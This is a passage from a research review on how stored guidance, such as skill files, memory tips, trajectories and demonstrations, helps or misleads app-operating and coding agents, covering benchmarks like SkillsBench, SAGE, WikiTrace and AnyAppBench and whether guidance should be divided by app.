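Skill files usually contain more detailed procedures than instruction files and can help much more. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested human-written skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work. Across 18 combinations of model and agent program, the skills raised average success from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know more of the standard procedures. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain is probably larger than a typical user would see.

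Standard-length skills raised success by 21.5 points, while comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 to 19 for tasks with one to three. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra skills added overhead or conflicting guidance, but they did not test which. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, partly because the agents never opened some of them and others were wrong. Agents that distill their own tips could have the same problems.

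Skills lowered the average result on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Li and colleagues blame skills that prescribed one elaborate procedure without stating when to use it or offering a simpler alternative, which is misapplied guidance rather than conflicting guidance. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, describes an earlier release in which results got worse on 16 of 84 tasks, on one by 39.3 points, and suggests conflicting guidance as a cause. Neither account shows that two skills contradicted each other.

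Ordinary public skills helped far less in *SWE-Skills-Bench* by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They wrote ten tasks for each of 98 software skills and ran every task with and without the skill in four combinations of model and agent program. With the skills, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. At the threshold they used, chance could produce up to about five significant results among 98 skills that had no effect.

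One of the largest individual effects occurred in a task where the agent had to put four files in a folder called ci. A skill contained a template for almost exactly the right kind of file, but the template's first line gave a different folder. The agent used that folder and failed 14 of 16 checks, although it had passed all 16 without the skill. Han and colleagues therefore recommend abstract guidance over templates with fixed paths and values.

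However, their most helpful skill gave concrete instructions for handling a program's settings with a particular library, and it raised the average score by 17.7 points. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill and in 20 of 40 without it. The tasks called for that library, whereas the folder in the template was wrong for its task. Removing every detail from the guidance would have prevented the failure with the template, but it would also have lost the gain from the library instructions.

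### General rules that clash

Rules that seem right everywhere can still contradict each other. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a page of general rules, two of which conflicted on the test tasks. One agent's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Universal lessons are hard for a distiller to identify from only a few tasks.

A general rule can also settle a conflict. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify printing messages while the code wrote them to a log. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the disagreement in 79 of 80 runs but usually still followed the file.

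Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. They attribute the original behavior to training, in which models learn to give tool output less authority than instructions. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) likewise found that a short written rule overrode existing code in 59 of 60 trials, while a code example did so in 38 of 60. General text that names a definite choice can clearly change an agent's actions.

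For an app agent, the corresponding rule would be to trust the current screen over a stored tip. That would help if a tip mentioned a button that no longer exists, but not in notes app B, where the Back arrow is on the screen and nothing there contradicts the tip to press it. The sentence about code also helps only when the file is out of date, as it was in all 40 projects. If a team had written a new convention into its file but not yet updated the code, the same sentence would make the agent keep using the old convention.

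## The case for making the agent judge guidance before following it

Separate stores, conditions and general lessons all help keep wrong guidance out of the prompt, but none can keep out all of it. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors*, point out that app updates often change the steps a task requires. Screens also change with advertisements, short promotions, personalization and A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of a page. Since no store can keep up with all these changes, they argue that an agent should learn to act correctly even when its guidance is imperfect. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, such an agent can apply a memory, use it only under the conditions that evidence supports, or reject it when better evidence contradicts it.

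Agents often choose badly among these options. They followed about two in three of the wrong tips in the WebArena experiment, and noticing a problem does not always stop them. In a case from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a stored memory recorded that the user generally preferred a model called Atlas because it was familiar and quick to configure. The task was to summarize finance reports, and the agent recommended Atlas even though it acknowledged that a rival, Boreal, had better numbers.

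### Training a model to label its guidance

Unlike the other remedies, Han and colleagues' system, SAGE, retrains the model that operates the app. Its guidance consists of paths that describe, for each step, the screen before the action, the control to use, and the screen that should follow. A program collects the paths by exploring apps, much as KG-RAG does, and a vision-language model writes a task for each path. The program found about 148 distinct screens per app in 600 steps, whereas the best earlier explorer needed about 1,500 steps to find 101. But it reached the screens required for only 74% of the subtasks in three benchmarks, so an agent that relied on these paths would often have incomplete guidance.

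When the agent gets a task, a retriever supplies a path. Before each action, the model commits in writing to one of three labels, FOLLOW, PARTIAL or IGNORE, and then chooses the action:

p(a | s, h, g, m) = Σᵣ p(r | s, h, g, m) × p(a | s, h, g, m, r).

Here a is the action, s the current screen, h the actions so far, g the goal, m the retrieved path and r the label. The formula adds up the three ways of arriving at an action, one for each label. In practice, the model writes one label and continues from there.

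Three checks determine the label:

1. Does the path serve the same goal as the task?
2. Do the agent's actions so far match the beginning of the path?
3. Does the current screen support the path's next step?

The model labels the path FOLLOW if it passes every check and IGNORE if it serves another goal. Otherwise, the model labels it PARTIAL and lists the steps it still judges reliable.

To train the model, Han and colleagues took correct paths and altered them in five ways, so that they knew the right label each time:

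| Change to the correct path | What it imitates | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Successful retrieval | FOLLOW |
| Different wording | A renamed button | FOLLOW |
| Steps removed | An incomplete record | PARTIAL |
| Ending replaced with a wrong branch | A menu that has moved | PARTIAL |
| Irrelevant steps added | Advertisements and permission requests | PARTIAL |
| Path to a different goal | A retrieval error | IGNORE |

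The screen, task and correct action stay the same across all six versions, so the model cannot do well by always copying the path. A larger model writes the reasoning for the training examples, but it is given the correct label and action and only has to justify them. The trained model may learn to write similar justifications without basing its choice on them.

The checks would not save the shopping list in notes app B, and neither would a rule to trust the screen over a stored tip. A path from app A that ends with pressing Back has the same goal, matches the agent's actions so far and names a button that is on the screen, so it passes all three checks. SAGE's training probably doesn't teach the model to notice differences between apps, because the wrong endings and wrong-goal paths come from the same map of screens as the correct path.

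### What the training changed

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with ordinary training, in which the model learns the correct actions but sees no paths until the test. On 245 test steps from the apps they had explored, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in choosing the next action changed as follows when it received a path:

| Path | Ordinary training | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +13.1 | +20.4 |
| Reworded | +4.9 | +15.5 |
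| Irrelevant steps added | +3.7 | +11.8 |
| Steps removed | −1.6 | +9.0 |
| Wrong ending | −3.7 | +8.2 |
| Different goal | −1.6 | +6.1 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from the same model without a path. SAGE also had the larger average gain on the four other models tested.

The last row is odd because a model that ignored a path to a different goal should do as well as it does with no path, not six points better. The path may reveal something useful about the app's layout. But the model may also do badly without a path because SAGE's training examples all include one, and that would inflate every gain in its column. The ordinary model has the opposite handicap, since it first sees paths during the test. The comparison therefore shows that SAGE makes a model benefit more from paths, but not how much more accurate the model is overall.

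A fairer test of the label is an ablation in which Han and colleagues trained the models on the same paths and actions, again with written reasoning but without explicit labels. Across five models and three datasets, paths then raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 7.9 points when the training included labels and 3.1 points with no extra training. The label thus accounts for about half of the improvement from training.

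Some of this skill carried over to unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained each model on one dataset and tested it on another, paths raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points with SAGE and 3.2 with ordinary training. SAGE did better in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and datasets. But the models still had difficulty rejecting a path outright. Paths to a different goal lowered accuracy in 12 of the 30 combinations with SAGE and in 20 with ordinary training.

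The models were also better at recognizing good guidance than bad guidance after real app updates. People labeled paths from one version of an app as FOLLOW, PARTIAL or IGNORE, according to how well they suited another version. The models' average F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the true cases it finds, was 91% for FOLLOW, 59% for PARTIAL and 64% for IGNORE. An agent that makes this many mistakes about outdated paths will still follow some of them.

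Results on whole tasks are mixed. The researchers gave two models paths of all six kinds on 144 tasks and averaged the results. After ordinary training, the paths lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's success rate by 6 to 10 points on each of three benchmarks, compared with having no paths. With SAGE, they raised it by 7.7 points on MobileWorld and 0.3 on AndroidLab, but lowered it by 2.6 on AndroidWorld. They also lowered the second model's success rate on AndroidWorld by 1.7 points with SAGE. However, the test included a larger share of wrong paths than a good store would.

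### Checking the run behind a lesson

An agent can judge a lesson more easily if it can see where the lesson came from. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a memory called WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary and the complete record of the run behind it. A language model reads each finished run and writes up to three lessons, each stating what to do and when the lesson applies. It also writes the summary, which lists the decisions that seem to have mattered and the observation that supports each one. The program never merges or deletes lessons, so some contradict each other.

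All the lessons go into the prompt. The instructions tell the agent to look at a lesson's source run if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, came from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, or if an action fails.

The complete record of a run still contains details that the lesson may have left out, such as the app. If an agent in notes app B had both tips about Back, it would notice that they conflict and check the records of the two runs, where it could see that the tips came from different apps. If it had only the tip from app A, which came from a successful run, it would have less reason to check the record.

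Lee and colleagues describe an agent that resolved a real contradiction this way during a task in PlanCraft, which is based on crafting items in the game Minecraft. One lesson recommended a procedure, and another, from a failed run, incorrectly ruled it out. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no access to the runs followed the wrong lesson and failed. In that case one lesson was false, but both tips about Back are correct, so finding the successful run behind one of them would not tell the agent which to follow unless it also noticed the app.

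To find out how memory causes failures, the researchers collected 355 failed runs by agents using five memory systems. In each case, the agent had solved the same task three times without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one. It attributed 20% of the failures to a wrong lesson, 12% to a sound lesson used outside its scope, 13% to a sound lesson the agent misused, and 8% to following one lesson when another was better. It found no link to memory in the other 48%.

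In one of the out-of-scope failures, an AppWorld user asked the agent to do what a friend named Ronald had requested in a text message, which was to order some items and send him a payment request. The agent did both. It then recalled a lesson about replying by text to contacts who ask for information, and sent Ronald a confirmation. Nobody had asked for one, so the agent failed the task.

Average scores can hide such failures when memory also helps with other tasks. Lee and colleagues therefore measured them separately:

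regression = P(failure with memory | usual success without memory),

where usual success means solving the task in at least two of three attempts. Across eight groups of tasks, regression averaged 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. In a typical trial, the agent failed 26 of 649 such tasks instead of 39. The average score rose from 87.0 to 90.2, compared with 79.5 for an agent with no memory.

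An agent's results vary between runs even without memory. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. The lessons alone therefore made the agent more consistent, and WikiTrace increased its consistency further.

Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the source runs, but the two agents differed in other ways. WikiTrace's instructions warn that explanations of failed runs are often wrong, and they state whether each lesson came from a success or a failure. The other agent was not given the warning, and for most lessons it was not told the outcome of the run. On the three text-based benchmarks, WikiTrace also did better in runs where the agent never opened a source, by 0.6 to 12.4 points depending on the tasks. Some of the benefit probably comes from telling the agent which lessons to distrust.

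When the agent looked at the source because an action had failed or a lesson seemed doubtful, it scored 10.4 points higher than the agent with lessons alone, compared with 3.7 points higher when nothing had gone wrong. The agent chose when to look, so these figures do not isolate the effect of looking.

WikiTrace cost only 17% more per task than the lessons alone. However, it puts every lesson in the prompt, which is practical for the 141 lessons in one of its household memories but not for a large store covering many apps. A larger store would need a retriever, and the agent could question only the lessons that the retriever returned.

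### Withholding guidance until the agent needs it

Chen and colleagues tested a policy that doesn't require the agent to judge anything. The agent first attempts the task without a tip, and if it fails, it tries again with one. With Qwen3.5-27B and tips that were all correct, the success rates were:

| Policy | WebArena subset | MemTrapBench |
|---|---|---|
| No tip | 40.3% | 22.5% |
| Tip at every step | 41.6% | 53.2% |
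| Tip only after a failed attempt | 50.6% | 53.7% |

On the 77 WebArena tasks, always giving the agent the tip gained only one task, while giving it only after a failed attempt gained eight. Even a correct tip can lead an agent to fail a task it would otherwise have solved. Waiting for a failure avoids this, because tasks the agent solves at the first attempt stay solved.

The retry policy also gives the agent a second attempt, which might help even without a tip. On MemTrapBench, a second attempt with no tip raised success only from 22.5% to 25.1%, so most of the gain there came from the tip. The researchers did not make this comparison on WebArena. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the retry policy was no better than a constant tip. Both reached 35.1% on WebArena, and on MemTrapBench the retry policy did worse (30.5% versus 36.4%).

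In principle, the policy should also limit the harm from wrong tips, since the agent would see them only on tasks it had already failed. But like FGSE and DiscernMem, it needs a signal that the agent has failed and a task that is safe to repeat, and an agent on a user's phone often has neither. Chen and colleagues describe the result as diagnostic evidence, not a recipe for deployment.

In *AdaMEM* (2026), the agent proposes an action and then decides whether to request records of similar situations, without having to fail first. Its prompt recommends requesting them when it is unsure. Proposing an action first may offer some protection, because agents with a firm plan of their own were less likely to adopt a wrong tip. It will not help an agent that is confidently wrong, such as one that assumes Back saves a note in every app.

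Filtering tips by relevance was no substitute for judging when they would help. Chen and colleagues repeated their WebArena test of ordinary retrieved tips but showed only those that scored well for relevance. Qwen3.5-27B's small gain became a loss of 1.7 points, and Qwen3.5-9B's loss grew slightly, to 2.3 points. The losses with the filter could be due to chance, but there was no sign that it helped.

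### Warning the agent to verify first

A simpler approach would be to leave the tips in the prompt and tell the agent to verify them before acting. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-27B on MemTrapBench. The instruction reduced the harm from wrong tips by 17.2 points, leaving a loss of about 4. It also reduced the benefit of correct tips by 11.0 points, leaving a gain of about 19.7. The agent became more reluctant to follow tips in general.

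Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the tips are wrong. If w is the share of wrong tips, the warning raises the average success rate when

17.2w > 11.0(1 − w),

which means when w is more than about 39%. On these figures, an agent with a mostly reliable store would complete more tasks without the warning. The calculation counts every failure equally, however. If following a wrong tip could delete a file or send money to the wrong person, the warning might be worth having even if few of the tips were wrong.

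### When the agent should ask

Sometimes neither the store nor the screen contains the information needed to choose between two memories. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* introduces TANGLE, a benchmark of only such cases. In 193 of them the right memory depends on an unstated context, in 121 the user's habits keep changing, and in 227 sources disagree. In one of the disagreements, a written policy and a verbal exception differ on how to file an insurance claim, and nothing shows whether the exception is valid.

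No single answer is correct in these cases, so two language models graded how the agent handled the conflict. They gave up to four points each for noticing the conflict, explaining it, expressing suitable confidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. None of the five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an average of 15 points out of 20. All five scored lowest on asking. In a balanced sample of 60 cases, one grader gave the models an average of 3.27 points for noticing the conflict and 1.54 for asking. The grading may be somewhat harsh, since a response that explains what to do in each context can be useful without a question.

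An agent can ask about a conflict only if its memory system has stored both sides. Four memory systems that extracted memories from long conversations kept the whole conflict in 46% to 92% of cases. If a system keeps only one side, the agent has no reason to doubt it. Searching for opposing words is also a poor way to find conflicts, because a detector that did this caught only 18% of them. It might well miss the conflict between "press Back" and "tap the check mark", which contain no opposite words.

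Fixed rules, such as trusting the newest memory or always asking, also fell short. The researchers therefore had the model choose among six responses before writing its answer: commit to one memory, give a separate answer for each condition, ask the user, verify, postpone the decision, or try something reversible. All three models matched their recommendations to the evidence better, but the overall benefit varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly improved overall because its answers covered less of what the user needed to know.

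TANGLE's conflicts concern users' lives, and the closest equivalent in an app is a question about what the user wants. If someone has two notes apps and asks for a shopping list without naming one, the agent should probably ask which one to use. But the agent can often find out for itself what a button does. In app B, it could create a one-word note, press Back, and check whether the note is still there before typing the list.

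## Whether the app is the right boundary

Keeping a separate store of guidance for each app makes sense if advice from one app is often wrong in others and advice from the same app is usually right. Supporters of explicit conditions and of general lessons, two other proposed remedies, expect useful guidance to carry over between apps. Experiments show that apps differ a great deal, though less in some categories than in others. The idea that a single app is consistent has weaker support, because apps change with updates, accounts and settings.

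### The same task in different apps

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* measures how much the app matters when the task stays the same. Its benchmark, AnyAppBench, dates from September 2026 and has 100 task templates in ten categories, such as notes, contacts and clocks. Each template runs in every app of its category, which gives 520 task-app pairs across 52 apps. Eleven of the apps come from AndroidWorld, and 41 are new. "Set an alarm for 6:00 PM" is the same task in every clock app, and a program then checks that an alarm is active for that time. The researchers kept a pair only if a person could finish the task with the agent's six basic actions, such as tapping, swiping and typing.

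With every app weighted equally, the 11 agents that worked from the instruction alone completed 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a drop of 11.4 percentage points (95% interval 9.1 to 14.1). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of these agents, fell from 81.1% to 52.1% on the templates taken from AndroidWorld. In one task, GPT-5.1 had to create a contact and mark it as a favorite. It succeeded in Google Contacts, but in an app called Right Contact it entered the name and number and never saved them.

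Developers tuned several of the agents on AndroidWorld, so practice in its apps might explain some of the drop. The new apps may also be harder for any agent, because the researchers chose them for their varied interfaces. The drop was about as large on newly written templates, so practice on AndroidWorld's tasks does not explain it.

The difference between apps depends heavily on the category. Averaging the published results over all 13 agents in the study and all ten templates gives these success rates:

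| Category | Apps | Hardest app | Easiest app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 3 | 33% (OsmAnd) | 38% (Organic Maps) |
| Text messages | 4 | 59% (QUIK SMS) | 74% (Simple SMS Messenger) |
| File managers | 5 | 32% (Total Commander) | 57% (Fossify File Manager) |
| Clocks | 6 | 31% (Clock You) | 83% (Google Clock) |
| Contacts | 5 | 14% (Connect You) | 70% (Google Contacts) |

Two apps can be equally hard and still need different taps, so similar success rates do not prove that tips would carry over. But some apps are near copies of each other. Fossify Clock began as a copy of Simple Clock's code, and five of the 13 agents scored the same in both. A strict filter by app would withhold a tip learned in one from an agent using the other, even though the tip would very probably be right there too.

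### A plan that suits every app

The researchers also tested guidance that named no app. Gemini 3.1 Pro read only each task's instruction and wrote a short list of sub-goals. Five small agents then attempted the tasks with and without the list. In the categories of messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks, the sub-goals raised success by 3.2 points, from 37.8% to 40.9%. In the other five categories, they lowered it by 3.5 points, from 18.3% to 14.8%. Over all 5,165 pairs of runs, the agents completed 29 fewer tasks with the sub-goals than without.

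The effect also varied between apps in the same category. Success rose by 22 points in Google Contacts and fell by 15 in Simple Contacts Pro SE, although the agents had the same sub-goals in both. Finding the controls in an unfamiliar app seems to have been harder for these agents than knowing the steps, and a list of steps does not show where the controls are. If so, a shared store of plans, like the one in Mobile-Agent-RAG, would also need app-specific records.

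AnyAppBench is good evidence that controls and workflows are specific to apps, but it includes no retrieved tips and no separate store of tips for each app. The drop in agents' success in new apps shows that they need help there. It doesn't show whether tips from another app would mislead them or whether tips from the same app would restore their success. The sub-goals are also weak evidence against general lessons, because a model wrote them without having used any of the apps.

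### Updates within one app

An app keeps its name when its interface changes. Han and colleagues, whose system SAGE trains a model to judge stored paths, compared old and new versions of 20 popular apps on 176 tasks. Only 44% of the tasks kept the same trajectory between versions. For the rest, the new version added or removed steps, moved the entry point to a feature, renamed controls, or introduced detours.

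Han and colleagues then gave three fine-tuned models correct trajectories from the old versions. All three did noticeably worse on the new versions than on the old ones. That comparison does not show whether an outdated trajectory is worse than none. The standard behind the 44% figure is also strict. A trajectory counts as changed even if the only difference is a renamed button that an agent would easily recognize.

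Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TransBench*, provide more detail about individual screens. They collected screenshots from 81 widely used apps and found significant differences between the old and new Android versions in 74.6% of cases. In 20 pairs of screenshots, they classified every element, such as a button or icon:

| Change in the new version | Share of elements |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6% |
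| Different layout only | 10.0% |
| Different text or icon only | 2.0% |
| Both | 13.6% |
| Added | 30.8% |
| Removed | 14.0% |

About 57% of the old elements kept their text and icon, while about 46% kept their place. A tip that names a button should still work after an update somewhat more often than one that gives coordinates, but neither is reliable. Some of the versions were far apart (the shopping app Jingdong went from 12.0.0 to 13.6.8), so a single small update would usually change less.

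Updates can change how an app behaves, so a store for one app can hold two records that conflict even though both were correct when the agent made them. If an update to notes app A makes Back discard the note, the old tip and its replacement both belong to app A, and a filter by app returns both. Coati identifies an app by its package name and signature, which normally stay the same through updates, so these identifiers would not normally separate the two tips.

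Adding the version number would separate the two tips, but each new version would start with an empty store, even though many old records would still be right. It would be better to keep the old records and mark them as unconfirmed until the agent has used them successfully in the new version. A version number also doesn't account for the A/B tests and regional differences that Han and colleagues mention, which can give two people different screens in the same version on the same day.

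No one has compared the effect of updating an app with the effect of switching to a different app on the same scale. Two unrelated notes apps probably share far fewer than 44% of their trajectories. If so, the app is still a useful label but not a sufficient one.

### Apps with no records

When guidance is stored separately for each app, an agent has none for a new app. KG-RAG and SAGE address this by exploring the app in advance, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that this exploration mostly can't reach screens behind a login.

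Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach with video in *GUI-Xplore*. They recorded explorations of 312 apps, averaging more than 20 minutes each, and built an agent that turns a recording into a map of the app's screens. They report a 10% improvement over earlier methods in unfamiliar apps. The test used multiple-choice questions, such as which sequence of operations leads to a goal, so it measured knowledge of the app, not success in operating it. Sun and colleagues argue that developers' design choices keep knowledge from carrying over between apps, so that experience with PayPal, for example, is no guide to WeChat. That is plausible for a payment app and a messaging app, but less so for two clock apps.

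The other option is to borrow tips from a similar app. AutoGuide's guidelines from one shop, for example, helped in another. A program could search the current app's records first, and search similar apps' records only if it found nothing suitable. Borrowed tips would need to be labelled with the name of their app, so that the agent can treat them with more caution than tips from the current app.

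A store can also be divided by skill instead of by app. *AgentBrew* (2026) does this with notes that a stronger model writes for a weaker one, because a single pool returned notes from one skill on unrelated tasks. The program looks for tool names in the request, then compares the request with a list of descriptions, and if neither identifies the skill, it uses the actions in a trial run. It then ranks only the notes filed under that skill. Such a store can help in an app the agent has never used. But in the invented notes apps, the skill would be saving a note, so both tips about Back would be filed together.

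### Screens that many apps share

Lu and colleagues distinguish screens specific to one kind of app from "fundamental" ones that most apps have, such as the home page, the messages page and the user's profile. The fundamental screens make up 1,050 of their 1,459 screenshots. Because the researchers set out to collect both kinds, this count is weak evidence of how often an agent meets each, but it suggests that much of an ordinary app resembles other apps.

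Some screens are identical across apps. When an Android app asks for permission to use the camera, the operating system normally draws the dialog. With a strict division by app, an agent would have to relearn how to handle that dialog in every app, although one shared tip would be enough. A store for the operating system, searched alongside the app's own, would solve this for system dialogs, but not for profile pages, which each developer builds separately even though they look alike.

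### Tasks that span several apps

A task that starts in a maps app and ends in a notes app can't be filed under a single app. Such tasks are also harder. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in phone agents, the agent M3A completed 46.4% of tasks in one app and 30.0% of tasks involving four. Agent-S2's completion rate fell from 50.0% to 10.0%. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to having to carry information between apps, though tasks with more apps probably differ in other ways too.

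Guidance for one app at a time doesn't cover these transfers. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) instead gave an agent demonstrations of whole workflows. For each of 33 office tasks, which used three to five applications each, the demonstration was a stronger agent's successful run of the same task. A program divided the run into subtasks and showed the agent detailed steps for the current one and a checklist of the others. The rate of complete success rose from 17.2% to 35.4%, and the average share of each task completed rose from 67.9% to 81.1%.

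Runs were longer with the demonstrations, at 216 steps instead of 173, because agents without them often stopped after doing only part of the work. Those agents lacked knowledge of what remained to be done across the applications, which a store of tips for each application would not contain. This supports keeping plans in a shared store, as Mobile-Agent-RAG does, although its experiments never compared separate and pooled stores for the screen-level records.

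### Accounts and modes inside one app

Even a single version of an app can require different actions in different situations. In one *UI-Mate* task, the agent had to set which bullet a character fires in Godot, a program for making games. Without a demonstration, it chose the right file but attached it to one copy of the character in the current level, instead of to the reusable template the game uses to make all such characters. The two operations look nearly identical on screen. Because both happen in Godot, retrieval by app could return a tip to attach the bullet file to the character in either situation, although the tip would be right only in the template.

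Guidance that works for one account may also fail for another in the same app. For example, an administrator's shortcut is useless to someone whose account lacks the menu it starts from. *ShardMemo* (2026), a method for searching agents' memories, is based on the observation that a relevant memory may still be off limits because of the user, session, time, tool or current permissions.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) provides some evidence that the user matters as well as the tool. Its memory has separate sections for what applies to everyone, to one user, to one agent, and to one user working with one agent. One set of tests gives each agent its own mode for building software and checks whether other agents' modes appear in its memory. The researchers conclude that an agent's lessons need their own section to keep them away from other agents. In another test, agents with memory from all the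 sections kept to 84 to 90% of what they should have. With a different user's memory, they kept to only about a quarter but passed just as many tasks, so the difference would not show up in the success rate alone. The agents in that study are not operating apps, but a shared phone or work account raises the same problem.

### How closely a demonstration has to match

If the app were the only thing that mattered, any demonstration from the right app would be about equally useful. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LearnAct*, tested this on 251 tasks in nine phone apps. Every agent got a human demonstration of a different task in the same app. The researchers measured how similar the two tasks were in their screens and in their actions, and used a cutoff on each to divide the tasks into four groups. The table shows how much one demonstration raised the share of steps at which the agent chose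 the correct action, in percentage points:

| Demonstration and task have | Tasks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | UI-TARS-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar screens and actions | 37 | +35.6 | +6.6 | +6.3 |
| Similar screens only | 49 | +33.2 | +6.4 | +5.5 |
| Similar actions only | 56 | +30.5 | +5.9 | +5.4 |
| Neither | 109 | +29.3 | +2.8 | +4.3 |

The order is the same for all three models. For UI-TARS, a demonstration with similar screens and actions helped more than twice as much as one where neither was similar. But even the least similar demonstrations helped, which gives some support to treating the app as a rough boundary. The cutoffs were high (cosine similarities of 0.94 for screens and 0.90 for actions), so many pairs in the bottom row still had a lot in common.

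Gemini gained much more than the other models, partly because it started at 19.3%. Retrieved demonstrations raised its score to 51.7%, and randomly selected ones raised it to 41.6%. More than two thirds of the gain therefore did not depend on finding a relevant demonstration. Some of it may have come from seeing what a correct action looks like. All of these models are older, and they were scored on matching single actions to a recorded human run, which is easier than finishing a task.

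Liu and colleagues took every demonstration from the same app, so they could not test whether a demonstration from another clock app with similar screens and actions would be more useful than one from the same app with different screens and actions. That comparison matters most for deciding whether the app is the right boundary.

Even a demonstration of the same task can lower an agent's score. *UI-Mate* reports that such demonstrations raised the average score on 30 desktop tasks from 40.3% to 65.8%, but lowered the score on four of them. The Tencent team suggest that the agent misapplied the procedure or that the procedure conflicted with the current screen. They chose tasks that the agent had failed on its own and a stronger agent could solve, so the average gain is larger than usual.

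The team also recorded people doing 45 tasks that were related to the test tasks but not identical. They tried ten of these and found an overall benefit after repeating the demonstrated segment to match the number of items in the new task, but the results were too unstable to report as a main finding. If a different number of items causes problems, retrieving guidance from the right app is not enough.

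### An experiment that would settle it

The closest experiment concerns conversations. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) compares searching all stored memories with searching only one namespace, a labeled section of the store. Over 3,767 queries, the limited search found more of the needed memories at every limit on the number of results, and every model that read the results gave better answers.

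Searching a smaller section leaves fewer items to retrieve by mistake, so the researchers also cut the candidates down to the same number without regard to namespace. Searching within the namespace still did better. But the answer to a question about a conversation is presumably in that conversation's namespace, whereas a useful tip for one app may come from another app.

An equivalent test for apps would give the same agent the same tasks and the same collection of tips, and change only which tips the program may search:

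1. all of them,
2. those from the current app,
3. those from apps of the same kind, or
4. a random selection as large as the current app's store.

The program would return the same number of tips each time and keep the prompt the same length. Either all the tips would name their app or none would, since the label might help by itself. The limit on which tips the program may use has to apply before the search. *ShardMemo* points out that a program that searches everything and then deletes what it may not use can fill its few results with items it has to discard.

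AnyAppBench would suit this well because it has several apps of each kind and checks success automatically. Half of the templates could supply the tips and the other half the test. The number of paired runs needed to detect a difference δ between two of the searches, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × d / δ²,

where d is the share of pairs in which one run succeeds and the other fails. In the experiment with sub-goals, d was 16%. Detecting a difference of five points would then take about 500 pairs, or two runs of each of the 260 test tasks. Runs in the same app tend to succeed or fail together, so a careful test would need more.

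If the app is a good boundary, searching only the current app's tips should work better than searching the full pool or the random selection. If tips from apps of the same kind worked as well or better, the boundary would be too narrow. The test should also include apps with no tips and apps that have changed since the agent collected its tips, because a store limited to one app is likely to do worst on those apps.

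## How finely to divide guidance, and how general to make it

Guidance for the right app can still be stored in an unhelpful form. A program can keep an agent's run whole, cut it into subtasks or condense it into tips. It can also search for guidance once per task or every few steps. These choices determine how finely the guidance is divided. How general to make each item is a separate choice, though a short tip usually leaves out more than a full record.

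No setting has proved best everywhere. Detailed records help the agent a great deal when they come from the right kind of task, but they can mislead it when they come from a similar task with one step fewer.

### Measuring what earlier experience does

In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) had an agent learn two kinds of task in turn and measured how each affected the other. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, task A is to "put X in Y" and task B is to "put a clean X in Y". The instructions differ by little more than a word, but task B needs an extra step at a sink. In BabyAI, a set of simulated rooms with colored doors and objects, task A mixes three kinds of instruction (go to an object, pick one up, open a door), and task B is always to find an object.

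The agent attempted 200 tasks of the first kind and stored a memory after each one, whether it had succeeded or not. It then attempted 200 tasks of the second kind while using and adding to the same store. Finally, it took a test of 100 new tasks of each kind. Two measures compare the result with a store built from one kind of task only:

forward transfer = Acc_B(A, then B) − Acc_B(B only)

backward transfer = Acc_A(A, then B) − Acc_A(A only)

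Acc_B(A, then B) is the success rate on task B's test with a store built from A and then B, and the other terms are defined the same way. Forward transfer is negative if learning A first makes the agent worse at B. Backward transfer is negative if learning B afterwards makes the agent worse at A, which amounts to forgetting even though the store still holds everything about A.

Neither measure compares the agent with one that has no memory. An agent can have negative forward transfer and still do far better than it would with an empty prompt, or have positive forward transfer and do worse, and both happened in these experiments.

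### Trajectories and insights

Hu and colleagues first compared two forms of memory. One was the full trajectory of a run. The other was a set of about three insights that a language model had distilled from it, such as checking countertops first because portable objects are often there. The program retrieved one trajectory or one set of insights per task, using BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. The agent ran on the model Qwen-Plus. On task B, it achieved these success rates:

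| Environment and memory | No memory | Store from B only | Store from A, then B | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, trajectories | 54% | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld, insights | 54% | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| BabyAI, trajectories | 49% | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 |
| BabyAI, insights | 49% | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 |
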